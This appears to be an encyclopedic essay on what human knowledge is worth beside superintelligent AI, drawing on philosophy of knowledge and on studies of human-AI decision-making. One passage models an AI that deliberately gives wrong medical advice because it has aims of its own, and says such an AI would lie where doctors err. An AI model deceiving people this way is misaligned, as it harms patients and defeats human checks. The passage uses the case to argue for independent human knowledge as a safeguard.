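# The Value of Human Knowledge Beside Superintelligent AI

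## What does it mean to ask what human knowledge is worth beside a superintelligence?

What human knowledge is worth beside superintelligent AI is a question in the philosophy of knowledge and the theory of value. The question is whether it would still be worth anything for people to know, understand and discover things themselves if machines could reason and find things out far better than they do. Philosophers asked why knowledge is worth having long before there were computers. A machine that could supply nearly any answer on request would make the problem much more practical, since schools, laboratories and many people's life plans rest on the assumption that knowing things matters.

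In the last lines of *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, a short paper on whether machines can know anything, Raymond Anneborg (2020) imagined an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. "What will our human ability to know be worth then?" he asked. He gave no answer, and thought people might have to wait until the end of the century for one. One sentence before that question, he had asked a slightly different one, about what value people should assign to knowledge. The ability to know is the capacity to get knowledge, so someone who learned everything from a reliable machine could have a great deal of knowledge and hardly any of the ability. The worth of knowledge and the worth of the ability to know are therefore separate questions, and there are others.

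### What counts as a superintelligence

Anneborg took his description of the machine from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the word its usual meaning of an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes them.

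A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects and does best at work that can be divided into parts. Bostrom imagined a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and smarter by at least the margin that separates people from chimpanzees or dolphins. It can do intellectual tasks that people, in practice, cannot.

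Which of the three forms of superintelligence comes first may matter quite a lot for the worth of human knowledge, even if it hardly matters for many other purposes because, as Bostrom thought, any of them could eventually build the other two. A person with enough time could have found out whatever a very fast mind finds out, so a person could presumably follow its findings too, at least in parts. This may not be true of a quality superintelligence. Bostrom allowed that some problems may require concepts too deep or too complicated for present-day humans to discover or use, in which case people might receive an answer and never understand it, however thorough the explanation. This is only a possibility, because many people can follow proofs they would never have found, and nobody knows how far beyond their own discoveries people's understanding can reach.

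The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" leaves room for exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, by the physician John Sotos (2021), includes a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that beats people in all but three of 20 domains. In a few domains, even a superintelligence could not do better than a competent person. Perfect play at noughts and crosses leads to a draw, so a child who has learned the game does as well as any machine.

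Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance alone. He took no position on whether such a system would be conscious, and he warned against mistaking cognitive power for goodness or wisdom, because a system could solve nearly every problem it faced and still get a few of the biggest ones wrong. His definition also doesn't settle who has the right to make decisions.

The definition is also comparative. When a machine overtakes people at solving differential equations, everyone who could solve them before still can. If their ability then loses some of its worth, that is only because something better now exists. Much of the disagreement is about whether the worth of knowledge and understanding depends on such a comparison.

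### Knowing, understanding and being able to find out

A belief is true if it matches the facts, and it can match them by luck. A patient might be sure that a tablet will cure her only because she has confused its name with that of another drug. If the tablet happens to cure her, her belief was true, but few people would say she knew it would work.

Philosophers have long disputed what turns true belief into knowledge. Anneborg worked with an answer from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who treats knowing as a kind of performance. An attempt to get at the truth is accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it exercises a competence, and apt if it succeeds because of that competence. Competence requires a skill, a person in fit shape to use it (awake and sober, say) and a suitable situation, such as enough light to see by. On this view, a person knows something when their attempt to get it right is apt.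 Sosa added a higher level, at which a person also reflects on the belief and competently judges it to be sound instead of guessing. Anneborg was not sure that he agreed with Sosa's definition, and used it mainly to argue that the machines of 2020 reached only the lower level. The definition matters here because it ties knowledge to the knower's own competence, which makes it awkward to apply when an answer comes from a machine and most of the competence was the machine's.

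Understanding demands more than knowing. It means grasping why or how something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. The physicist David Deutsch illustrated the difference with the planets in *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*. Suppose someone memorises a formula that yields every planetary position in the astronomical archives. The formula covers infinitely more cases than the archives and may be more accurate, since the archives contain errors of observation. But memorising it does not improve the person's understanding of the planets' motion. For that they need an explanation, such as Einstein's account of gravity as the curvature of space and time.

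Knowledge and understanding also differ in how people acquire them. The computer scientist Heidari and the philosopher Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that people can acquire knowledge by testimony, which means learning something because someone tells them, but must grasp a thing themselves to understand it. A teacher can lay out every step, but the pupil still has to see how the steps fit together. Heidari and Mohseni include three abilities in a community's understanding: explaining a claim along with its assumptions and limits, challenging it and if necessary rejecting it, and continuing to exercise the necessary skills without depending wholly on one AI system. This is a broad use of "understanding", and it may be clearer to call the last of these an epistemic ability, which is a person's capacity to find out, judge, explain or understand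 something. A person can have this ability without using it, as a chemist does on holiday.

"Worth" can mean instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it brings about, or final value, which it has if it is worth having for its own sake. Many things plausibly have both. Heidari and Mohseni claim that understanding does. In their view, it is an achievement valuable in its own right (they call this value "intrinsic"), and it lets a community foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including those of the machines it relies on.

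A better machine threatens the two values in different ways. Instrumental value depends on the alternatives. A paper map becomes less useful once everybody carries satellite navigation, even if the map is as good as before. Final value does not obviously work like this, since someone who enjoys understanding the tides for its own sake has lost nothing when a machine understands them better. People easily confuse the two. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) contrasts science as a tool for solving problems with science as an account of the world that human minds can follow, and warns that AI could leave people with only the tool. That sounds like a claim about final value. The paper also warns that people could come to depend on AI to explain theories as well as to produce them, which is at least partly a concern about what might go wrong. Someone could share this second concern without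 sharing the first.

### An oracle and a cure

Heidari and Mohseni open their paper with an oracle that correctly answers any question, such as a request for a vaccine against a new virus, without explaining why the answer is correct. In the 1990s, Deutsch had imagined a weaker oracle, a gift from an extraterrestrial scientist, that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing.

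Deutsch argued that such a device would leave scientists with nearly all their work still to do. Given the plans of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it could not have designed the ship or explained how to prevent the explosion. To prevent it, people would have to understand how the ship was meant to work. Deutsch remarked that, in a sense, people already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment they carry out.

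This is convincing about Deutsch's oracle. It does not carry over to one that supplies the design as well, and a machine that met Bostrom's definition would presumably be good at explaining too, explanation being a domain in which people take some interest. So the example has to allow for an oracle with no convenient gaps. Say that an oracle, meaning an AI system that answers questions and does nothing else, supplies the recipe for a drug that cures a disease, and will explain the drug to anyone who asks. Five things are then worth separating:

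1. the cure, that is, the patients' recovery;
2. knowing that the drug works;
3. understanding why it works;
4. having worked it out;
5. keeping the ability to work such things out.

The first is an outcome. The other four are conditions that people may or may not be in, and all five come apart.

Patients can recover without anybody knowing what cured them, if a hospital gives them the drug along with a dozen others. Conversely, everyone may know that the drug works while no factory is able to make it. Knowing without understanding is common in medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of its mechanism, as Heidari and Mohseni note, and they still use lithium that way. (Their proposal for drugs that an AI finds is to allow the use of any that pass clinical trials, and to enter them in the scientific record as "verified but not yet understood".)

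A good medical student normally understands medicine without having worked any of it out. The reverse is also possible, since whoever first showed by trial that lithium helps patients worked out that it helps without discovering why. The fourth item therefore has two versions, understanding something and working it out, and a person can achieve one without the other.

The fifth item, the ability to make discoveries, is the easiest to overlook. If an oracle finds a cure that a laboratory would have found in another ten years, the laboratory's members lose the discovery but keep all their skill. Another laboratory might find the cure itself, but if its last member then retires without training a successor, the ability is lost even though the discovery remains to its credit. Heidari and Mohseni have cases like the second in mind when they insist that each generation of researchers must pass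 on its capacity to understand, and that an archive of results is no substitute. A reader might understand the oracle's explanation of this cure and still have no idea how to begin work on the next disease.

The oracle can hand over some of the five more easily than others. It can supply the recipe, and it can let people know that the drug works by telling them, provided they have good reason to trust it. Understanding takes effort from the learner, and what a quality superintelligence understands might be beyond any human learner. The oracle cannot give anyone the achievement of having worked out the answer, because a person who gets the answer from the oracle has not found it themselves. The oracle could be a superb tutor for the ability, but every question it answers is one that people no longer need to practise on.

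"Is human knowledge still worth anything?" is therefore several questions. Someone who answers no may mean that people could get their cures without it, which is compatible with answering yes because understanding a cure is a good thing to have in a life. The answer also depends on whose knowledge is at issue. Not every patient needs to understand the drug, but if no person understands it, no person can spot a flaw in the oracle's reasoning. Heidari and Mohseni concede that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on slower, human-led research would lead to more deaths. Human understanding could be valuable without being valuable enough to justify that delay.

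### Some fields, or nearly all of them

By December 2026 machines had clearly overtaken people in some intellectual fields. No human could match the best chess engines. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, made with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It came with no paper for people to read, and Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain it. Machines had not clearly overtaken people in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2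 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including those two leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Sotos uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. His examples are a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold. The leading models of 2026 fit neither of his categories well, because they are much too broad to be savants and too uneven to count as superintelligences on Bostrom's definition.

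Whether machines surpass people in some fields or in nearly all of them is more than a difference of degree, because it changes what people can still contribute. Sotos pictured a person and a savant as one combined system, at least as good as a human at everything and better in the savant's own domains. In that partnership, people still need knowledge to choose the question, notice when an answer makes no sense and use the result. If machines are better in nearly every domain, that contribution shrinks, perhaps to the exceptions allowed by the word "virtually". Chess and mathematics are therefore good evidence about what happens to people's interest in knowing when machines overtake them at one thing and the rest of their competence remains useful, but weaker evidence about a world in which machines are better at almost everything.

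Heidari and Mohseni assume an AI that already does the main work of science faster than human researchers, with fewer errors and less bias. This seems the right approach, because their defence of human knowledge then does not depend on defects that the next model may not have. They do not assume, however, that such an AI would act on human values. Even if an oracle could answer every question about the drug correctly, people could still have no way of their own to tell whether it had.

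## Is knowing something worth anything apart from its results?

Suppose everything the oracle says about the drug is correct and people have good reason to trust it. The patients then recover whether or not any human knows how the drug works. If it would still be good for someone to know, the value must lie in the knowledge itself or in some result other than the cure. Philosophers have argued about a closely related question since Plato, and much of their work is useful here.

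### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares two guides to the town of Larissa. One knows the way, while the other has never been there and has only a right opinion about which road to take. Both get their party to Larissa. Meno objects that the man who knows will always find the road, while the man with an opinion will sometimes miss it. Socrates replies that the second guide won't miss it as long as his opinion is right, and Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than right opinion.

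Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues could move and ran away unless their owners tied them up. He says that true opinions do a great deal of good while they stay, but they tend to run out of the soul until a person fastens them by working out why they are true. Then they become knowledge, and they last. Socrates admits that this is a conjecture and is sure only that knowledge and right opinion differ.

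On this answer, knowledge is worth more than true belief because it is more dependable in use. Miranda Fricker (2007), in *The Value of Knowledge and The Test of Time*, thinks that Socrates was on the right track and that recent philosophers have missed the point by comparing knowledge with true belief at a single instant. Suppose a faulty smoke alarm goes off at random and wakes you, and you get everyone out of the house. There happens to be a fire in the basement, so you had a true belief but not knowledge. Knowledge would not have got anyone out faster, but it makes a difference over a longer period. A traveller to Larissa may meet a passer-by who insists that the town is the other way, or a signpost that pranksters have turned round. A traveller with only an opinion about the road may well turn back, while one with evidence has a reason to doubt the signpost.

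The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* points out that dogmatists cling to their beliefs harder than people who know things, because people who know things respond to evidence. A pig-headed traveller with a true opinion would walk straight past a misleading signpost. So knowledge isn't always more stable than true opinion, though Socrates's answer seems right about what usually happens. His answer also depends on the traveller having nothing else to keep him on the road. If a reliable guide directed him at every junction, he could lose his true opinions and still go the right way.

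### The swamping argument

Many philosophers, called reliabilists, now define knowledge, roughly, as true belief that comes from a reliable source, such as good eyesight or a sound method. Linda Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), argued that they cannot explain why knowledge is worth more than true belief. A reliable espresso machine is good to have because espresso is good. But a good cup of espresso is just as good if it came from a machine that usually produces sludge. Zagzebski thinks that, in the same way, a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source.

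Duncan Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, asks whether anyone would pay extra for one of two identical cups of coffee because of the machine it came from. He sets the argument out in steps, which go roughly like this:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
2. Coming from a reliable source is valuable, in a belief, only as a means to the belief's being true.
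3. So a true belief from a reliable source is worth no more than any other true belief.
4. Knowledge is true belief from a reliable source.
5. So knowledge is worth no more than true belief.

Philosophers call this the swamping argument, because the value of the truth swamps whatever value the source had. Pritchard points out that it applies to reliabilists and to anyone else who thinks that truth is the one basic good in matters of belief and that evidence and justification are good only as ways of getting it.

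Alvin Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, replied that if a reliable machine made a good espresso and you still have the machine, the next cup will probably be good too. Likewise, a person who knows something probably has a method that will produce more true beliefs later. Pritchard objects that this value belongs to the machine, not the cup. He seems to be right, and his correction is useful for thinking about AI because it places the value in a person's ability to find things out rather than in any particular thing they know.

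### Credit, and a princess's dress

Other philosophers think the coffee comparison leaves out the knower. John Greco and Wayne Riggs share Sosa's view that knowing is a success due to the knower's own competence, and all three add that the knower deserves credit for it. Sosa's usual comparison is with archery. An archer who aims badly, sneezes as she shoots and hits the target anyway has a hit that doesn't reflect well on her. If she hits it because she shot well, it does. On these theories knowing is like the skilful hit, and a skilful success is worth having for its own sake, over and above whatever the hit is good for. (Theories of achievement try to say when this is so, and whether the task has to be difficult.)

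Zagzebski agrees that credit matters but thinks it cannot help as long as we picture a belief as a person's product, like coffee from a machine. The coffee tastes no better if the machine deserves credit for it. She proposes that believing is more like acting. A good motive makes an act better, and in her view a belief reached out of love of truth can be better in the same way. One difficulty is that people can apparently gain knowledge from terrible motives. For example, a torturer who wants to know how long it takes to break a prisoner may find out.

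Fricker objects that all such theories get the explanation backwards. People value careful, honest inquiry because it tends to get them the truth, rather than valuing the truth because it comes from such inquiry. This objection seems fair against Zagzebski. It is less convincing about archery, where nobody wants holes in a target for their own sake and people put up the target to have something to be good at. Some inquiry, such as solving crosswords, is like archery. Medical research is not, and there Fricker's order of explanation is surely the natural one.

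A case from Jennifer Lackey causes more difficulty. A visitor arrives at the station in Chicago, asks the first adult she meets the way to the Sears Tower, and gets correct directions. Most people would say that she now knows the way. She deserves a little credit, because she wouldn't have asked just anyone or believed any answer, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. People who learned nearly everything from a superintelligence would nearly always be in her position. If the extra worth of knowledge lies in the credit the knower deserves, most of their knowledge would lack that extra worth.

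On Zagzebski's account, people who received their truths as a gift would lose only what is admirable about knowledge. She separates the admirable, which people earn, from the desirable, which is simply good for them, and remarks that health and safety are just as good if nobody has to work for them. True belief is desirable in this way, and credit makes knowledge admirable as well. Sosa and Pritchard have disagreed about a similar case. In *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, Sosa supposes that Big Brother brainwashes people into believing the whole of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, all of it true. He denies that this would be wholly good, even if knowledge were all we cared about. Pritchard answers that instant knowledge of the same contents would be very desirable if someone offered it to you. They may both be right, because Sosa's victims have no choice, while Pritchard's beneficiary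 accepts an offer.

One can also answer the swamping argument by questioning whether two things that are alike in themselves must be equal in value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it more than an exact copy, and they value it for its own sake, because it was hers. So a thing's final value can depend on its history. One might object that the dress is only a means for admirers to feel connected with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for such a connection may explain how admirers came to value the dress without being their reason for valuing it, since admirers don't regard the dress as useful.

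If this is right, a true belief that someone worked out could be worth more than an identical one that they stumbled on. Machines would also pose little threat to this kind of value, since nothing they discover later can change how a person came to hold a belief. But the example only establishes that such value is possible. We would still need an argument that a belief is more like the dress than like the coffee, and people's intuitions about dresses don't provide one.

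Some philosophers deny that knowledge has any extra value to explain. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is just true belief, so it cannot be better than true belief. Few have followed him, because on his view a patient who believed correctly that a tablet would cure her, but only because she had mixed up two names, would have known it. Goldman and Olsson accept Sartwell's view for one weak sense of "knowledge", and this has some plausibility: a quizmaster who wants to know which contestants know the capital of Mongolia doesn't ask how they got the answer. Jason Baehr distinguishes knowledge from true belief but argues that the credit theories, examined closely, give us grounds for denying that knowledge is worth more.

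### The people who only follow

Both of Socrates's guides have a true belief about the road to Larissa, but they differ in how they came by it and how firmly they hold it. A superintelligence makes another comparison more pressing, between people who know something and people who don't know it while someone else does. The travelers whom the guide leads are in the second group, although Plato doesn't discuss them. They reach Larissa too, even though they may have no opinion about the road at all.

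A view about one of these two comparisons hardly resolves the other, though they are easy to confuse. The followers lack knowledge even if Sartwell is right that it is nothing more than true belief. If Greco is right, they lack the credit as well as the truth. Neither view settles whether it is bad to be a follower.

The swamping argument does carry over, though, if we replace truth with arrival, and it should worry anyone who thinks that knowing matters. If a true belief about the road is valuable only as a means of getting to Larissa, and the travellers are already there, then having known the way adds nothing. If understanding the drug is valuable only as a means to a cure, and the patients are cured, then the understanding adds nothing either. This argument is as good as the one about coffee, but it depends on whether having the truth is good only for what one can do with it.

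The best-known test of this is the experience machine in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank, unaware that you were there. He thought that people have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and they want contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured for them. If he is right, something matters besides how a life feels from the inside.

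Hedonists, who think only pleasure is good in itself, can reasonably reply that people may refuse the machine because they worry it will break down or because they prefer the life they are used to. Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. Nearly half chose to stay. Hedonists can also explain why people want contact with reality. Losing touch with it generally causes suffering, so people learn to want that contact, and they still want it in an imaginary case that leaves out the suffering. This explanation is plausible, but a similar one is available for almost any desire, and hedonists don't usually offer one for the desire for pleasure.

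Even if Nozick is right, the experience machine gives defenders of human knowledge less support than they need, because it is mostly about being deceived, which is different from being ignorant. People in the tank are wrong about nearly everything in their lives. The followers on the road don't know the way, but they know that they don't, and they needn't be wrong about anything. Most of us would be outraged to discover that our whole life had been staged for television, but not to discover that the pharmacist knows more chemistry than we do.

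We can test ignorance separately from deception by comparing two people who live equally pleasant lives beside an oracle and are not deceived about anything. One finds out what the stars are and where her species came from, while the other never asks. If the first life seems better in at least this respect, as it probably will to many people, then knowing has some value of its own. This intuition is weaker than the one about the tank, however. It also seems to depend on what she learns, since it would be hard to say what her life would gain from knowing the serial numbers of the oracle's spare parts.

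### When the machine knows more

None of this depends on how much the machine knows. Yet people's worry is usually that their own knowing is worth less because the machine knows more than they do.

That inference is sound for some goods. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods, whose worth to their owner depends on where the owner stands relative to other people. A place near the front of a queue is one. Hirsch's own example was a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Eyesight is mostly not positional, since you can read as well as before when your neighbour gets new glasses.

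Some knowledge is clearly positional, meaning that its value depends on who else has it. A share tip is worth money only while few people know it, and a poker player gains nothing from knowing a hand that everyone can see. What experts can charge depends on how many others can do the same work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Edward Craig's suggestion that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. Whether people pick someone depends on whom else they could ask. A woman who has always told her village which mushrooms are safe may find that nobody comes to her once everyone can ask a superintelligent AI. That would be a loss to her even if she had never charged for her advice.

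Price and usefulness are different. Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Commodious Knowledge*, observe that truffles cost more than bread because they are scarce, though bread does far more to keep people alive. Some knowledge is also worth more when others have it, such as knowledge of a language, which is little use if only one person speaks it.

Even final value sometimes depends on comparison with others. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also discuss things that people may value for their own sake because they are rare or unique. Suppose that a scholar is the only person alive who can read a certain script, and treasures the fact. If an oracle can read it at sight, she loses something she valued for its own sake. To the extent that she would also mind learning that a colleague abroad had been able to read it all along, what she treasured was being the only one. The rest of what she valued was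 being able to read the inscriptions, and she can still do that.

Outside such cases, knowledge doesn't become worthless because someone else knows more. If it did, nearly everything that anyone knows would be worthless, since somebody else has always known it better. A child who learns why the moon has phases knows less astronomy than any astronomer, and no sensible person tells her that this is a reason not to bother. Astronomers are few and busy, however, whereas a superintelligent AI could answer her whenever she wanted, and that availability would be new. A superintelligence that answered nobody would leave a plumber's knowledge worth exactly what it was before. The AI lowers the worth of people's knowledge by answering their questions, not by knowing more than they do, so it lowers the worth their knowledge had as a source of answers.

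### The case that only results matter

A philosopher who thinks knowledge has only instrumental value will say that this concedes the whole argument, because the purpose of knowledge was to supply answers. This view deserves more serious consideration than it tends to get from people whose jobs depend on what they know.

The view that knowledge is valuable only for its results fits how people behave. They find out what they need or enjoy knowing and ignore the rest. Sometimes they are better off not knowing. A walker who has to jump a ravine to reach safety may lose his nerve because he knows how easily he could fall short, and Zagzebski would rather not know exactly what the surgeon is doing to her leg. The view can also explain why knowledge seems good in itself. Goldman and Olsson suggest that people learned over a long time that knowledge is usually useful, and came to value it even where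 it isn't. They offered this in defence of knowledge, but an instrumentalist can argue that it only explains why people value knowledge for itself, without showing that they are right to, since misers came to love money in much the same way.

The fact that scholars take truth seriously is only weak evidence that it is valuable for its own sake. Pritchard defends truth as the basic good of inquiry, but thinks it most plausible that its value in life generally is instrumental. Sosa compares inquiry to the coffee business, where everything is done for the sake of good coffee, yet nobody concludes that good coffee is valuable for its own sake.

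An instrumentalist can say that human knowledge would keep some of its value beside a superintelligent AI. The results of knowledge include the pleasure of finding out and the relief of satisfied curiosity, and people get these only from what they have grasped themselves. Human knowledge would lose any value that doesn't depend on a human having it, but the instrumentalist can regard that loss as no more regrettable than the loss of skill at trimming lamp wicks. The instrumentalist does have to accept that if a drug gave people the same pleasure and every other benefit without the knowledge, nothing of value would be missing. Anyone who rejects that implication is relying on the same intuition as Nozick's tank example.

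Writing in Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd warns that AI tempts people into a merely instrumental view of intelligence, and argues that there is value in the hard work of acquiring knowledge as well as in having it. But much of Mudd's case for learning rests on its effects, which include making people tolerant of frustration, skilled in argument and able to examine their own prejudices. An instrumentalist could value all of these effects, and the disagreement would then be about whether people could get them some other way.

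Trivial truths are the hardest evidence for opponents of instrumentalism to explain. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Sosa's example is counting the grains in a handful of sand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds someone who memorises a foreign phone book without being able to use a telephone. If knowledge were good for its own sake, these people would be steadily gaining something valuable, which hardly anyone believes.

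One reply is that each of these truths is worth a little, and that people have better things to do. Zagzebski allows that every true belief may have some intrinsic value, but notes that the value could be so small that any inconvenience outweighs it. She rejects the more popular reply, that a truth becomes worth knowing when somebody is interested in it. In her view, a passion for sand doesn't make the number of grains any more worth knowing. Rawls disagreed about a similar case, and thought that counting blades of grass really was the good of a man who enjoyed it. Zagzebski suggests that the knowledge that matters most consists of truths that belong to a good life, but admits that she can't defend this without a general account of a good life.

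Kelp and Simion would consider knowledge across a whole life rather than one truth at a time. They suggest, speculatively, that a flourishing human life has to contain a certain amount of knowledge. On this view knowledge is part of such a life rather than a means to it, as a slow movement is part of a symphony. That would explain why the grass-counter's latest total adds nothing while a life with no knowledge would be a poor one. An instrumentalist will ask why that life is poor if it is pleasant enough, and it is hard to see what could settle the matter except people's considered judgements about lives like those of the two oracle-owners. Trivial truths do refute the idea that every piece of knowledge is worth having for its own sake, but they don't rule out that some pieces are.

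They also make the quantity of a superintelligence's knowledge rather unimportant, since most of it would be trivial to us. Nobody's life is worse for not knowing line nine million of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though many people would like to know why the hypothesis is true. They want understanding, which Jonathan Kvanvig ranks above knowledge, and they would want it just as much if the machine had proved nothing else.

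## What practical use would human knowledge still have?

People mostly want knowledge because it helps them decide what to do. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information, which is how well you can expect to do if you decide with a piece of information, minus how well you can expect to do without it. Information that couldn't change your decision has no value in this sense, however accurate it is.

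### The doctor and the AI

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses, and only the right treatment will help. If nobody can tell which illness it is, you may as well toss a coin, and half of such patients will recover. A doctor who is right 80% of the time raises that to 80%, so her knowledge is worth 30 percentage points.

An AI that is right 99% of the time could also diagnose these patients. If its errors are independent of the doctor's, she is just as likely to be right about the patients it gets wrong as about any others. Among a thousand patients, the two will then disagree about roughly 206. The AI will be right about 198 of those and the doctor about 8. Nobody can tell in advance which 8 they are, so the best policy is to follow the AI every time, and the patients would do equally well if the doctor had never examined them.

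This is because the doctor's opinion makes her answer four times as likely as the alternative (80 to 20), while the AI's opinion makes its answer 99 times as likely. When opinions are independent, you multiply the odds of those who agree. Three doctors who all disagree with the AI have combined odds of 64 to 1, which is less than the AI's 99 to 1, but four have odds of 256 to 1. So it would take four independent doctors to overrule the AI, and they would so rarely all disagree with it that consulting them would raise the cure rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

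Doctors help much more when the AI is weaker. If the AI is right 85% of the time, one doctor still adds nothing, but a majority vote between the AI and two independent doctors is right 91.2% of the time. All three are right in 54.4% of cases, the AI and just one doctor in 27.2%, and both doctors without the AI in 9.6%. If the second doctor learned everything from the first and makes all the same mistakes, their agreement counts as only one vote, and accuracy falls back to 85%.

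Now suppose the AI might be giving deliberately wrong advice, because it has aims of its own or because someone has tampered with it. If the chance of this is one in ten, the AI's answer is still right about 89% of the time, and following it is still the better choice. Once the chance passes about 19%, the answer is right less than 80% of the time, and the single doctor is more reliable. Two independent doctors who agree are more reliable than the AI once the chance passes about 5%, and three once it passes about half a percent. Widely shared human knowledge could therefore be a sensible protection even against an AI that hardly anyone suspects.

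These thresholds are probably too favourable to the doctors, because they assume that the doctors' errors are independent of the AI's lies. An AI that meant harm would presumably lie about the patients whom doctors tend to misdiagnose.

The doctor's opinion can also regain some value if the hospital can do something besides choose a treatment, such as run a slow, expensive test that shows which treatment is right. If it tests only the 206 patients, out of a thousand, on whom she and the honest 99% AI disagree, it catches 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes. Without her opinion, it would have to test all thousand to catch all 10.

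### How different do the errors have to be?

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses when a person who has to estimate something, such as the size of an effect, gains by taking an AI's prediction into account. If the person knows how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, anything the AI knows that the person doesn't will improve the estimate. By the same reasoning, anything the person knows that the AI doesn't will improve the AI's estimate. This is consistent with the case of the useless doctor, because she has to choose between two treatments, and a little extra knowledge can adjust an estimate without changing a choice. If she and the AI were estimating a dose, and her typical error was ten times as large as the AI's, the best combination would give her opinion a weight of about 1%, which would hardly justify paying for her time.

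People usually don't know how good an AI is at a new task. Byun and Wilder prove that a person can still be sure of gaining from the AI if its errors are unrelated to the person's own or tend to offset them. If both tend to err in the same direction, the person can be sure of a gain only if the AI is informative enough, and the person's own judgement poor enough, to make up for the overlap. They describe this second case as a step from complementing people towards replacing them.

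They then measured the overlap using OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between people's errors and the model's was 0.96, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. On predictions of the results of social-science experiments, it was 0.22. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view reduced the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and made it negative on the experiments, but the combined forecasts improved only slightly.

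AI systems also make many of the same mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that Grok 4 improved groups of models more than its accuracy alone would suggest because it differed from the rest. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster can add more than a stronger one if its errors are uncorrelated with everyone else's. People might be useful in the same way, but only while the gap in skill is moderate, as the 99% AI shows. Beside a superintelligence, their independent judgment would add almost nothing on ordinary questions, unless there was reason to doubt the machine's aims.

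### Do people add anything in practice?

The doctor's opinion could not lower accuracy in the example, which assumed that everyone knew when to ignore it. If she had the final say and overruled the AI in a random half of their disagreements, accuracy would fall from the AI's 99% to 89.5%.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

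Two tasks from one of these studies show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, an AI of the same design 73%, and people using it 90%. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

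Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover newer, generative AI in their update, *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Every paper had been peer reviewed, which takes time, so many of the models tested were presumably well behind those of late 2026.

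Combinations of people and AI did better when each took different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues say it needs testing in controlled experiments, but it makes sense. A doctor who examines the patient while the AI reads the scan adds information from the examination, not just a second opinion on the scan.

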